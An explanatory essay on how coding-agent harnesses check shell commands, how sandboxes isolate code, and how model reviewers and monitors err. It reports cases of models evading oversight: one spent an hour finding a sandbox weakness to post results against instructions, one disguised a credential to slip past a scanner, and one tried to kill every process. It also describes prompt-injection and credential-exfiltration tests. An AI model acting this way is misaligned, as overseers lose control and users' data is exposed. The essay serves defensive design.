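# How closely to monitor AI agents that run code in sandboxes

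## How an AI agent runs code, and where it can be checked

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop. It requests an action, receives the result, and requests another until it has an answer for its user. In programming work the main tool is the shell, a text interface for giving commands to an operating system. With a shell, an agent can run tests, move files, install software, or write and run a script. Because some commands can do damage, the software that runs agents checks them and often runs them in a sandbox, an execution environment that limits what the code inside it can reach. Many products check less when a sandbox is in place, on the reasoning that the code can no longer do much harm. That reasoning depends on what the sandbox prevents and how this has been verified.

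### From request to result

A language model on its own only produces text. A program called the *harness* turns that text into actions. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) uses the term for everything between the person and the model's provider that a multi-step agent needs, including the loop, the tools, the permission rules and the stored conversation. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex use the same basic loop as the open-source agent OpenClaw, according to *Agents' Last Exam* (2026).

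Consider a user who asks an agent to fix a failing test. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a likely course for such a session: run the test suite, read the error output, find and read the relevant source files, edit them, and run the tests again. Suppose that the error output points to stale files from an earlier build and to a missing package. The model then proposes one command:

`rm -rf build && pip install examplepkg`

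The first half deletes the directory `build` and everything in it. The second half downloads a package from a public index and installs it. The example is invented, but both actions are routine in software work.

At this point the model has only produced a tool call, which is structured text, and no command has run. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows that in Codex, a call to the shell tool holds the command and can also set a working directory and a time limit. Joshi advises harness builders to treat the model's reply as "a request, not a decision".

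The harness now compares the request with its rules. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) sorts each action into allow, ask or deny, where "ask" means that a person must approve it. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), an action typically needs approval if it involves a path outside the working directory or a command that is not on a list of permitted ones. Users can also attach hooks, which are their own programs that the harness runs at fixed points in the loop. If a hook blocks the call, the model receives the hook's message in place of a result and can try again with a corrected call, according to *YUL* (2026). Joshi warns that a bare "denied" invites retries and workarounds, and recommends a message that names the source of the refusal and states that the action did not take place.

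If the check allows the command, the harness sends it to a *backend*, the place where commands run. The backend may be the user's machine, a container on that machine, or a sandbox that the user rents from a cloud provider. The *host* is the machine that a sandbox should protect, together with its files, credentials and services. A *container* is a group of processes that have their own view of files, network and users but share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. Other kinds of sandbox separate the code from the host more strictly. When run directly on the host, `rm` can delete whatever the user could delete. In a container, it can delete only files visible there, but those include the user's real project if the harness shares that directory with the container.

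An agent described as running in a sandbox may have only its shell tool sandboxed. Bolin writes that Codex's sandbox applies only to its own shell tool, and that tools from other sources have to enforce their own limits. Joshi describes a similar gap for file tools that run inside the harness, because a sandbox around the processes that the harness starts does not restrict the harness itself.

Finally, the harness appends the command's output to the conversation and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call. Bolin reports that a single user request can lead to hundreds of calls. Most people won't read that many one by one. The outputs fed back to the model can also include text that strangers wrote, such as package descriptions, error messages and web pages.

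### Four places for a check

A harness can examine or limit the example command before it runs, in the environment where it runs, on the network, and in the logs afterwards. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes a similar sequence of permission rules and human approval before a tool runs, isolation from the host while it runs, and cleaned output and stored traces afterwards.

Only a check before the command runs can stop the whole action and let a person decide. But the check covers only the command's text, which can differ a good deal from its effect. If the model had written `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*` and the variable had been empty, the shell would have tried to delete every top-level directory on the system. Joshi lists other commands that run more than their text shows, including commands nested in other commands and short programs passed to an interpreter. The package is even harder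 to check, because the command contains its name but none of its code, and package managers can run code from a package during installation. Joshi proposes a strict reading for approving commands and a permissive one for refusing them. Under this standard, which Joshi's own harness did not meet, a command runs without a person being asked only if the harness reads every character exactly as the shell will.

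Limits inside the environment apply to whatever a command does when it runs, so they also restrict code that arrives with the package. They add little delay. Joshi reports tens of milliseconds per command for an operating-system profile, which is a list of rules on what a process may touch. However, such a profile checks only paths and operations, not their purpose. A process could rename a forbidden login file into a permitted folder and read it there, unless the rules also forbid the renaming. It could also write a startup file that runs later, outside the sandbox. Deleting `build` requires no such workaround, because an agent repairing a project needs permission to change the project's files.

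Traffic that leaves the sandbox is called *egress*. A harness can leave egress open, or it can block everything except connections made through a proxy to a list of approved sites. Joshi notes that with an open network, the only remaining defence against leaking secrets is to hide them from the agent. With a list, the example command could still reach the package index, but an installation script could not upload the user's files to a server that isn't on it. Somebody has to maintain the list and add an entry for each new download source.

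Logs come too late to save the directory, but people can use them to find out what happened and to catch harmful sequences of actions that look harmless one at a time. The log has to survive a crash and be stored where the agent can't access it. Joshi's design records each action with side effects in an append-only transcript before the action runs. A harness can also act on its log during a session. The one in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* checks for repeated identical calls and ends the run after too many failures in a row. These checks are meant to avoid wasted steps, but a security rule could work the same way.

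### Three sources of harm

How useful each check is depends on why the command is harmful. The simplest reason is a mistake, such as when the model deletes a `build` directory because it assumes the files were generated, but they are a week of the user's work. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) includes unclear requests and gradual drift over a long conversation among the dangers that need no attacker. Nobody has disguised a mistaken command, so a check before it runs has a fair chance of catching it. A rule requiring approval for any recursive deletion would catch this one, provided that the person approving it knows what the directory contains. A sandbox keeps the error from affecting the rest of the host. An egress list hardly helps, but the user can check a log to see what to restore.

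*Prompt injection* means planting instructions in text the model processes. Chhabra and colleagues separate direct injection, where the user is the attacker, from indirect injection, where the attacker controls outside material such as a web page. The user with the failing test is at risk from indirect injection, because a page about the error message might recommend `examplepkg`, which the attacker has published. The attack exploits the last step of the loop. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined four OpenClaw-type agents and found that all of them feed trusted and untrusted text into one shared context. A harness can mark outside text as data, but according to Joshi, the text can still influence the model. Chhabra and colleagues cite attacks that were adapted to the eight defences they faced and succeeded half the time. That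 figure is from 2025 or earlier and newer models may resist better, but this is no reason to treat a model's resistance as a security boundary.

Reading the command is a weak check against prompt injection, because `pip install examplepkg` is the same string whether or not an attacker suggested it. Keeping credentials out of the sandbox is more effective, since it leaves little for the package's code to steal. An egress allowlist limits where the sandbox can connect, but it has to allow the package index, which is where the attacker put the package. A reviewer can find the planted text in the log, next to the command that followed it.

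An agent may also pursue something its user did not ask for, even when no attacker is involved. An agent told to get rid of a test failure might delete the directory that contains the test. Chhabra and colleagues mention that researchers at Anthropic observed models resorting to blackmail or corporate espionage to reach their goals. In such cases, the check has to stop the same agent that writes the command, and that agent may have detailed information about the check. The Codex prompt, for example, describes the sandbox, the writable folders and the rules for when to ask for approval. Joshi lists cases that a harness must withstand, including a model that sets a "disable sandbox" flag on its own call or writes "already approved" in the description.

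Checks that depend on a command's wording are probably at their weakest against such an agent. Limits that hold however the agent words the command, such as giving it no writable host directory, are stronger. Logs matter more, because a series of commands can reveal an aim that no single command does.

### Confinement and the reference monitor

The problem of running untrusted programs is much older than language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives private data to a service program and wants to be sure that the program passes it to nobody else. Lampson argued that the service can still harm the customer after the system has blocked all unauthorised access. It can fail to perform as advertised, which leaves evidence in the form of wrong output, or it can leak the data, generally without any sign. Similarly, the deletion of the directory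 leaves evidence, while the theft of the credential generally does not.

Preventing a program from calling any other program is enough to confine it. Lampson called this "total isolation" and judged it impractical, because useful programs need services from the system around them, and each service could leak data. Lampson sorted the possible leaks into storage that an outsider can later read, legitimate channels such as the bill for the service, and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication, such as the program's effect on the load of the machine. Restricting the form of the bill could cut the leak through it to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating that leak would take much more far-reaching measures. The agent in the example likewise needs a service, the package index, to do its job, and it could leak data by encoding it in the names of the packages it requests.

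A year earlier Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, had set out for the US Air Force what a trustworthy check would require. The central idea is the *reference monitor*, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that program's user may do. The mechanism that carries this out has to meet three requirements:

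- it must be tamper-proof;
- it must always be invoked;
- it must be small enough for analysis and tests that are certain to be complete.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) found that the controls in commercial systems of the time were meant to contain accidents and failed against deliberate attack. Its term for the attacker, "malicious user", does not specify a motive, and it explains that the defence need not distinguish a foreign agent from a disgruntled employee. A harness can likewise treat an agent that follows planted instructions the same way as one that follows an aim of its own, at least when setting limits on what they can reach.

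Present harnesses fall short of these requirements. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues studied, file access control runs at the same privilege level as input processing, so an attacker who takes over input processing is well placed to interfere with access control. They left out coding agents because these run in more tightly controlled environments. Joshi built a harness and checked it against a list of 30 items, of which 11 held, 14 did not, and 5 remained untested. The rule that refusals come before every other decision was among those that failed. Joshi scored only this one harness, but a builder has little reason to exaggerate the faults of their own work.

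Anderson also pointed out that if a system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and verifiable. The study's example was a Honeywell computer whose hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory. Most of the operating system ran with that check switched off, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large for anyone to verify.

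A harness that stops examining commands because they run in a sandbox makes an exemption of the same kind. It exempts whatever code the model writes and whatever the package contains, and nobody has verified either. The exemption is sound only if the sandbox separates that code from everything worth protecting, and in that case the sandbox must meet Anderson's three requirements. How much checking the harness can drop therefore depends on the evidence that the sandbox provides this protection. For the example command, that means establishing whether `build` is a copy or the user's only version, whether the installed code can read any credentials, and where its traffic can go, because running the command in a container doesn't guarantee any particular answer.

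## What monitoring intensity consists of

A harness can reduce its checking in several ways, some riskier than others. It can examine fewer commands, or examine them only after they have run. It can replace the human approver with a program, give that program less to read, or record a suspicious command without blocking it. *Monitoring intensity* covers all of these choices, so two products described as reviewing an agent's commands may check them very differently.

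### Five dimensions

The share of actions examined is the easiest part of monitoring intensity to count. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions that Codex took inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review, and a second model reviewed the other 720. The second model could not have caught a harmful action among the 9,280, however good it was.

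The timing of a check determines whether it can prevent harm or only help repair it. In Claude Code's `acceptEdits` mode, the agent can edit files and run commands such as `rm` and `mv` inside the working directory without asking. Anthropic recommends this mode to users who prefer to review changes afterwards. That works for source files under version control, but not for a `build` directory, which projects usually exclude from version control.

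A monitoring system can use a list of patterns, a model or a person to check what the agent does. Checking against a list takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same input. A model can take account of what the user asked for, but its errors are hard to predict. A person may know, for example, that the files in a `build` directory took a week to make, but people are slow and become less attentive over time.

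Examiners also differ in how much material they receive. A pattern list is usually checked against one command. In the code editor Cursor, the reviewing model can also open a script that the command would run, and OpenAI has built a monitor that follows an agent's whole session. More material does not always help. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that its reviewing model was worse at catching actions beyond the user's request when it also received the agent's own messages and the output of its tools. It missed the fewest of these actions when it received only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic chose to give it the tool calls and the user's messages.

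A check may block the action, ask a person, raise an alert or only keep a record. Claude Code's reviewing model can block the agent from handing part of a job to a second agent, but it can only attach a warning when the second agent returns its results. Codex can export a log of approvals and tool results if the user turns this feature on. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends the log for audits and investigations.

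### Monitoring and restriction

A restriction limits what the agent can do whether or not anyone is watching. Codex has separate settings for restriction and monitoring. Its *sandbox mode* determines what commands can technically do, such as where they can write, and its *approval policy* determines when the agent must stop and ask for approval.

Monitoring that can block commands is much like a restriction, but it can miss variants of the command it is meant to block. A rule that refuses the text `git push --force` stops only that wording, while keeping the repository credential out of the sandbox stops a force push however the command is written.

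InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that safety depends on fixed limits on files, network and execution, and that permission prompts and safeguards in the model are not enough by themselves. InfoQ adds that Anthropic revised its designs after these limits failed at trust boundaries and along egress paths it had deliberately left open. Anthropic also calls its sandbox safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network or the host breaks the isolation.

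When its own staff work with Codex, OpenAI requires the sandbox, allows network connections to expected destinations, asks for approval for unfamiliar ones, and has a model review requests to go beyond these limits.

### Four current designs

Hermes Agent, developed by Nous Research, starts from the text of the command. Nous Research's *Security* describes these steps for a shell command:

1. Hermes refuses the command if it is on a fixed blocklist, which includes wiping the whole file system, or if it matches a deny rule that the user has written. Turning off approvals does not turn off either of these.
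2. Hermes compares the command with a list of dangerous patterns, such as recursive deletion or piping a download into a shell. If nothing matches, the command runs.
3. If something matches, the default "smart" mode sends the command to a second model. This model approves low-risk commands, denies clearly dangerous ones and passes uncertain ones to the user.
4. The user can allow the command once, for the session or permanently, or deny it. If no answer comes within five minutes, the command does not run.

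The command `rm -rf build && pip install examplepkg` would go to the second model because it contains a recursive deletion. On its own, `pip install examplepkg` matches nothing on the published list, so it would run without review. A better second model would not change that, because the pattern list determines which commands the model receives. Hermes skips the pattern check on container and cloud-sandbox backends.

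Cursor's Auto-review mode, its recommended default since May 2026, combines a sandbox with a *classifier*, here a small model that decides whether an action may run. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, calls on the user's allowlist run immediately. Other shell commands run in the sandbox if they can work within its limits. Calls that cannot, such as a command that writes outside the project, go to the classifier. If a sandboxed command fails because of a restriction, the agent may retry it outside the sandbox, and the classifier reviews the retry. When the classifier blocks a call, the agent can try another approach or ask the user.

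A sandboxed shell command in Cursor therefore skips the classifier. The sandbox allows access to Python's public package index by default, so the example command could delete `build`, download the package and run its installation code without any model checking it. A separate file-deletion protection setting can still require approval for the `rm`. The classifier and sandbox are also separate in Cursor's other modes. Allowlist mode has no classifier and an optional sandbox, while Run Everything has neither. Cursor's cloud agents, which run on their own machines, never require approval.

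In Codex, the user chooses a sandbox mode and an approval policy independently. The sandbox can be read-only, allow writing in the workspace, or be turned off. OpenAI lists three common approval policies: under `untrusted`, Codex requests approval before running any command outside a trusted set; under `on-request`, it requests approval when it needs to leave the sandbox; and under `never`, it doesn't request approval. The usual preset for a project under version control combines a writable workspace with `on-request` and leaves the network off. The user can also send approval requests to a reviewing model. OpenAI calls this Auto-review, the same name Cursor uses for a different system.

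In Codex, a command that would stay inside the sandbox can still need approval under the `untrusted` policy, but not under `on-request`. OpenAI states that Auto-review does not run for actions the sandbox already allows. So if the agent first tries the example command inside the sandbox under `on-request`, the reviewer receives a request only after the shell has deleted `build` and the download has failed for lack of a network.

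Claude Code's *auto mode* sends most shell commands to a classifier. It became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026, and according to Anthropic, newer versions start in it on every plan when a person is at the terminal. Anthropic says the user's rules for denying an action or asking about it apply first. Edits inside the project, file reads and searches then pass without review. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier unless a narrow rule allows them. Auto mode ignores rules so broad that they would allow any code to run, such as one permitting every `python` command.

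The classifier works in two stages. The first answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second considers the same material and reasons before it answers. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from that material so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to allow an action, and removes tool output because it can contain planted instructions. More than twenty rules describe what to block, with a few exceptions, including one for packages already declared in the project's manifest. Whether the classifier allows `pip install examplepkg` would therefore depend partly on whether the manifest lists that package. After a block, the agent receives the reason and may try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

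Anthropic describes auto mode and the sandbox for shell commands as independent layers that combine, with some exceptions. The exceptions may matter. Anthropic tells users who are testing whether the classifier reviews a `curl` command to repeat a failed test with the sandbox off, which suggests that some sandboxed commands skip the review. According to Anthropic, the built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. Codex's sandbox has the same limit.

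### Approval fatigue

Developers have moved from human approval to model review mainly because people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Both figures come from Anthropic's own usage data. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most commands are probably harmless.

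An experiment in the August post is better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

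The testers were not working on their own projects, and they might have been more careful with files they cared about. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. But the gap is wide enough that these limitations probably don't reverse it for routine work. Fewer prompts should help people stay alert, but the 17% figure shows that these testers missed most of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh.

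Many users avoid some or all approval prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's own users allowed every command beginning with `python`. A strict approval policy can thus lead to less monitoring than a moderate one if users respond by switching it off.

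Sandboxes reduce permission prompts because the harness no longer asks for approval of actions within the sandbox's limits. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing cut these prompts by 84% in its internal usage. This figure measures interruptions, not how many harmful actions ran unseen. In OpenAI's snapshot, each of the 720 actions that left the sandbox would have interrupted a user under manual approval. With Auto-review, the reviewer denied 7 of them. The agent found another way in 4 of those cases and stopped to ask in the other 3.

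### How often model reviewers err

A reviewer can fail by blocking a harmless action, a *false positive*, or by allowing a dangerous one, a *false negative*. The table below lists the developers' published figures, which are all self-reported, and converts detection rates into the share of dangerous actions missed.

| Reviewer | Test | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode (Anthropic) | 10,000 real tool calls by employees | blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
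| | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | missed 17% |
| | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | missed 5.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode (Anthropic, August 2026) | the dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | missed 11% |
| | synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | missed 7% |
| Codex Auto-review (Trębacz and colleagues) | real requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved | rejected 0.9% |
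| | synthetic actions that went beyond the user's request | missed 9.7% |
| | synthetic prompt injections of three kinds | missed 0.7% |
| | MonitoringBench (hard), a set of action sequences | missed 3.9% |

The two products cannot be ranked from these rows because the tests differ. In the MonitoringBench test, for instance, the reviewer succeeded if it rejected any action in a sequence, which is easier than rejecting a particular one. The 0.7% covers remote code execution, theft of secrets and uploads to outside servers. When OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering, the share missed rose to 9.8%, although OpenAI considered most of those misses too minor to block.

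The 17% miss rate is probably the most relevant figure for everyday use, since it comes from real sessions in which an agent overstepped. It is also the least precise, because about nine misses in 52 cases are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 30%. The classifier in that test ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the default is now Sonnet 5, so the current rate may be different. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not clearly authorise overwriting the history of a shared repository.

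Anthropic could have missed fewer overstepping actions if it had accepted more interruptions. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of overstepping actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second stage raised the misses to 17% and cut the false blocks to 0.4%, or from 850 to 40 in every 10,000 harmless actions.

An outside test gave a far worse result. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary, researchers ran auto mode on 128 scenarios and examined 253 actions. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 19.8% of those that did not. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary sessions, but they do show that the miss rate depends on which actions reach the classifier. Only 160 of the 253 actions were of a kind that auto mode sends to the classifier,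 and the miss rate among these was 70.3%. Some of the other misses may have been edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review.

Review by a model takes little time or money compared with review by a person. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) measured a median delay of 3.3 seconds per approval and a cost of $0.017 per task when the reviewing model received no evidence of a command's effects.

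### What the text of a command leaves out

Many commands can have the same effect. A user can delete a directory with `rm`, the search tool `find`, or a few lines of Python. A pattern list has to cover each form, and Nous Research acknowledges that its rules cannot follow every variable, alias, renamed program or script. It advises users who need containment to rely on operating-system permissions and an isolated backend with suitable limits on files, credentials and network access. Broader patterns would catch more, but would also match more harmless commands and add to approval fatigue.

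Scripts are a larger gap, because a program can delete files through its language's own functions without issuing another shell command. Hermes has a tool that runs Python scripts without checking their internal calls against the pattern list. When the agent works through a messaging service, Hermes therefore prompts for approval of the whole script before running it. In a local session where the user typed the request and is present to answer, it prompts only for shell commands that the script sends through Hermes itself.

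Model reviewers can do better here. Claude Code's classifier has instructions to judge a script that the agent wrote earlier in the session by its contents, and Cursor's can open the file. But neither approach reveals much about a compiled program. *Shall We Approve?* describes two tasks in which the agent ran exactly the command the user had requested. In one, a compiled deployment tool also overwrote a source file, and in the other, a database update also dropped three tables. Auto mode, using a non-default classifier model, allowed both.

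The paper's own method first runs the command in a sandbox and gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. In the first case the report showed that a comment had replaced the source code, and in the second that a database had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB. The reviewer blocked both commands, and the agent then completed both tasks safely. The report hardly changed the time or cost of the review, which took a median of 3.2 seconds and cost $0.019 per task. The trial run added about half a second for each command the reviewer allowed. This method uses the sandbox to strengthen monitoring, whereas the other products use theirs as a reason to monitor less.

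### Monitoring sequences of actions

OpenAI trained a model to work alone for long periods and found that reviewing its actions one at a time had limits. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to the model, saw behaviour that its tests had not caught, and paused the deployment.

In one incident, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to an internal channel, but the instructions for a public coding project were to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted them. Earlier models had given up at the same point. A harness that examines only requests to leave the sandbox would have had nothing to review during that hour. In another incident, a scanner blocked the model from using a credential, so the model disguised the credential and the scanner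 no longer detected it. OpenAI concluded that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the outcome.

Trębacz and colleagues had warned of this limit in April. They wrote that a model that hides its purpose could make a harmless-looking request to leave the sandbox, or act within the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions.

Before restoring access, OpenAI added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions, as it develops, for signs that the model is getting around a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who makes the final decision on whether to continue. Of the dimensions above, OpenAI mainly expanded what the examiner receives.

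OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of earlier situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was an attempt to kill every process the model had permission to kill, which timed out before it took effect. OpenAI gave no detection rate or false alarm count, but said that the first version was deliberately conservative and that it was still reducing unnecessary interruptions. It had also retrained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, so the monitor may not be the only reason there were no serious incidents in the first weeks after redeployment.

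## What a sandbox isolates, and what it leaves open

Hermes Agent, Cursor and Codex all examine fewer commands when running in a sandbox, but sandboxes differ in what they block. A sandbox can keep code away from the host's files and still let it send data to any server on the internet. Isolation is therefore easier to judge as a list of separate claims about what code in the sandbox can reach. AI Engineer, a site for developers, recommends "enforceable claims, not a technology label", and pairs each claim with the evidence it needs.

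### Seven properties

The statements below would suit the earlier example, in which an agent runs `rm -rf build && pip install examplepkg`, but another task would need different ones.

| Property | A statement that someone could check |
|---|---|
| Kernel boundary | The code makes its system calls to a kernel other than the host's. |
| Host files | The code can read one host directory, the project, and can write to none. |
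| Egress | Connections to the package index succeed, and connections to any other address fail, including the host's own. |
| Credentials | No file, environment variable or reachable service gives the code a working password, key or token. |
| Privileges | The code runs as an ordinary user and cannot become the administrator. |
| Resource limits | The code can use at most one processor core, 1 GB of memory and 200 processes. |
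| Persistence | When the session ends, nothing the code wrote remains except files the user exported. |

A *system call* is a program's request to the kernel, for example to open a file or a network connection. The sandbox's other properties depend on the kernel boundary, because the kernel enforces most limits on files, network access and privileges. Code that takes control of the host's kernel can remove those limits.

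A strong kernel boundary does not make the other statements true, though. If the harness shares the project directory with write access, the example command deletes the user's `build` directory whichever kernel it runs on. To steal a login, code must be able both to read it and to send it somewhere. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine set-up work but included a step to read the colleague's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and egress would have stopped it.

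Credentials are harder to list than files, because a rented cloud machine may have none on its disk and still get them on request from a *metadata service*, which answers at a fixed internal address. Google Cloud advises *GKE Sandbox* customers to block that address, so that a malicious program cannot look up details such as the project's ID. *Agent Sandbox* is an add-on for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines. Its policy rejects any sandbox that shares the host's network, partly because sharing it would let the code reach the metadata service.

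An attack can outlast the session it began in. Anthropic warns that instructions planted in an agent's memory or in a shared workspace load again each time the agent starts. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) recommends a new sandbox for every session, because a shared sandbox can carry material from one user to the next.

### Containers

Linux has no single container feature. KubeDojo's *Module 4.4*, part of a training course, explains that a *container runtime*, the program that starts containers, combines several features of the kernel:

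- *Namespaces* limit what a process can see. A process with its own network namespace has its own network interfaces, and one with its own process namespace cannot list the host's processes.
- *Control groups*, or cgroups, limit how much processor time and memory a group of processes can use.
- *Capabilities* split the administrator's powers into separate permissions, such as permission to load code into the kernel. The runtime can withhold each of them.
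- *Seccomp* filters system calls, so that the process can make only those its filter accepts.

Each feature can help make one or two of the seven statements true if someone configures it to. Namespaces hide the host's files, except for any directories the operator chooses to share. Cgroups limit nothing until someone sets a limit, and by default Docker sets no memory limit and leaves outbound network access open. Code in a container often runs as root, the Linux administrator account. A *user namespace* can map root in the container to an ordinary user on the host, which blocks several kinds of escape.

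Containers share the host's kernel, so a single kernel flaw is enough for an escape, as Podala Narasimha notes. An operator can also choose to remove the protection. A container in *privileged mode* has every capability and access to the host's devices. A container with access to the *Docker socket*, the channel for controlling Docker, can start other containers and give them access to the host's files. Developers use both options for ordinary reasons, such as building container images from inside a container.

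### Sandboxes for a single process

On a developer's own machine, coding agents often use a lighter sandbox that restricts one process and anything it starts. On macOS, Seatbelt makes the kernel check each operation against a profile. On Linux, bubblewrap starts a command in new namespaces that contain only the files the caller lists. Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, lets a program without administrator rights give up its own access to files and, in newer versions, network ports. All three leave the code running on the host's kernel, and none limits memory or processor time.

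A sandbox's protection depends on its profile. Claude Code uses Seatbelt and bubblewrap, and its default profile lets code read the host's files but blocks network access and writes outside the workspace. The files therefore stay secret only while the network is closed. If a user opens the network so that `pip` can work, the code can send out a key that it could already read.

An egress list can also have gaps. GitLab, which hosts and builds software projects, uses Anthropic's open-source sandbox runtime for agents that run remotely. The configuration in GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* allows connections to GitLab's own sites, `localhost`, and `host.docker.internal`, the name a container usually uses to reach its host. Code restricted by this list cannot contact most of the internet, but it may be able to contact services on the machine that the sandbox is meant to protect.

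### gVisor and microVMs

Two other designs address the shared kernel. gVisor, which Google developed, runs a second kernel as an ordinary program between the container and the host. Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox* explains that this program handles most system calls itself, so the sandboxed code has far fewer direct ways to attack the host's kernel. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly under gVisor. Google Cloud also warns that gVisor does not protect against every flaw in NVIDIA's drivers when the sandbox uses a graphics processor.

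A microVM runs its own complete kernel, and the processor's virtualisation hardware separates it from the host. Amazon built Firecracker to start microVMs quickly, and Kata Containers runs each Kubernetes *pod*, a small group of containers, in its own microVM. An attacker who takes over a microVM's kernel controls only that machine. To reach the host, the attacker must also exploit a flaw in the hardware or in the *hypervisor*, the software that runs the virtual machines. Google Cloud rates the isolation of its microVMs as stronger than gVisor's.

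A microVM separates the agent's kernel from the host's but does little beyond that. Docker Sandboxes, Docker's product for coding agents, runs each agent in a microVM. Docker's *Isolation layers* lists the hypervisor as one of five protections for the host. The others concern the network, a separate Docker engine, the workspace and a proxy for credentials. According to University of Cambridge guidance, an agent in such a sandbox can reach the project's working tree and whatever the active network policy allows. If that policy is open, the microVM would not stop the agent from sending the whole project to an outside party.

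Anthropic had this problem with Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs its code in a virtual machine. The virtual machine's isolation worked, but files left through a domain that the egress list permitted. Cowork's access to a host folder can be read-only or read-write. A third option, which suits the `build` example especially well, allows writing but not deletion.

Where a control runs also matters. According to Anthropic, two of six isolation mechanisms in Cowork's virtual machine operate outside the machine's own kernel and would survive if the agent became root there. The other four depend on that kernel. Anyone checking Cowork's properties should therefore test whether each property still holds after the agent has gained root.

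Strong isolation can also make monitoring harder. Companies that considered Cowork asked why their endpoint detection software, which watches programs on employees' computers for signs of attack, could not monitor what the agent was doing. The virtual machine that isolated the agent also kept that software out. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not live monitoring.

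Choosing an isolation mechanism leaves many other settings to decide, as Podala Narasimha's example of a hardened Kubernetes sandbox illustrates. One line of the configuration selects gVisor. Other lines deny the code a Kubernetes credential, prevent it from running as root, drop all Linux capabilities, make the main file system read-only, fix the exact version of the image, and limit processor time, memory and disk space. A separate network policy blocks outbound traffic. Someone who knew only that the sandbox ran on gVisor would know none of these other settings. The proposal includes no measurements, so it offers a list of reasonable settings but no evidence of how well they work.

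### Rating tools, host and network separately

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has to run agents that it suspects have dangerous abilities. In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, AISI describes its software for running them, which extends Inspect, its open-source program for testing models. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends in the commands that the model requests.

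The toolkit's protocol classifies isolation on three axes. *Tooling* covers which tools the model has and whether it can run code at all. *Host* covers whether it can escape to the host or compromise it. *Network* covers what it can do to outside systems, including the internet. An agent in a plain container with no network access would be strictly isolated on the network axis but less so on the host axis. The reverse would be true of an agent in a virtual machine with open internet access. At AISI, a senior owner and a technical lead choose the isolation for each test by weighing its risks. AISI currently worries most about accidental damage to infrastructure, although it increasingly runs tests in which the agent tries to escape on purpose.

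The toolkit includes plugins for Docker, Kubernetes and Proxmox. Proxmox runs full virtual machines, and AISI intends it for high-risk tests. Inspect also has a built-in sandbox type named `local`, which isolates no files by itself. According to AISI's *Sandboxes*, it runs the code in the same file system as the test, and AISI recommends it only for tests that already run inside another sandbox.

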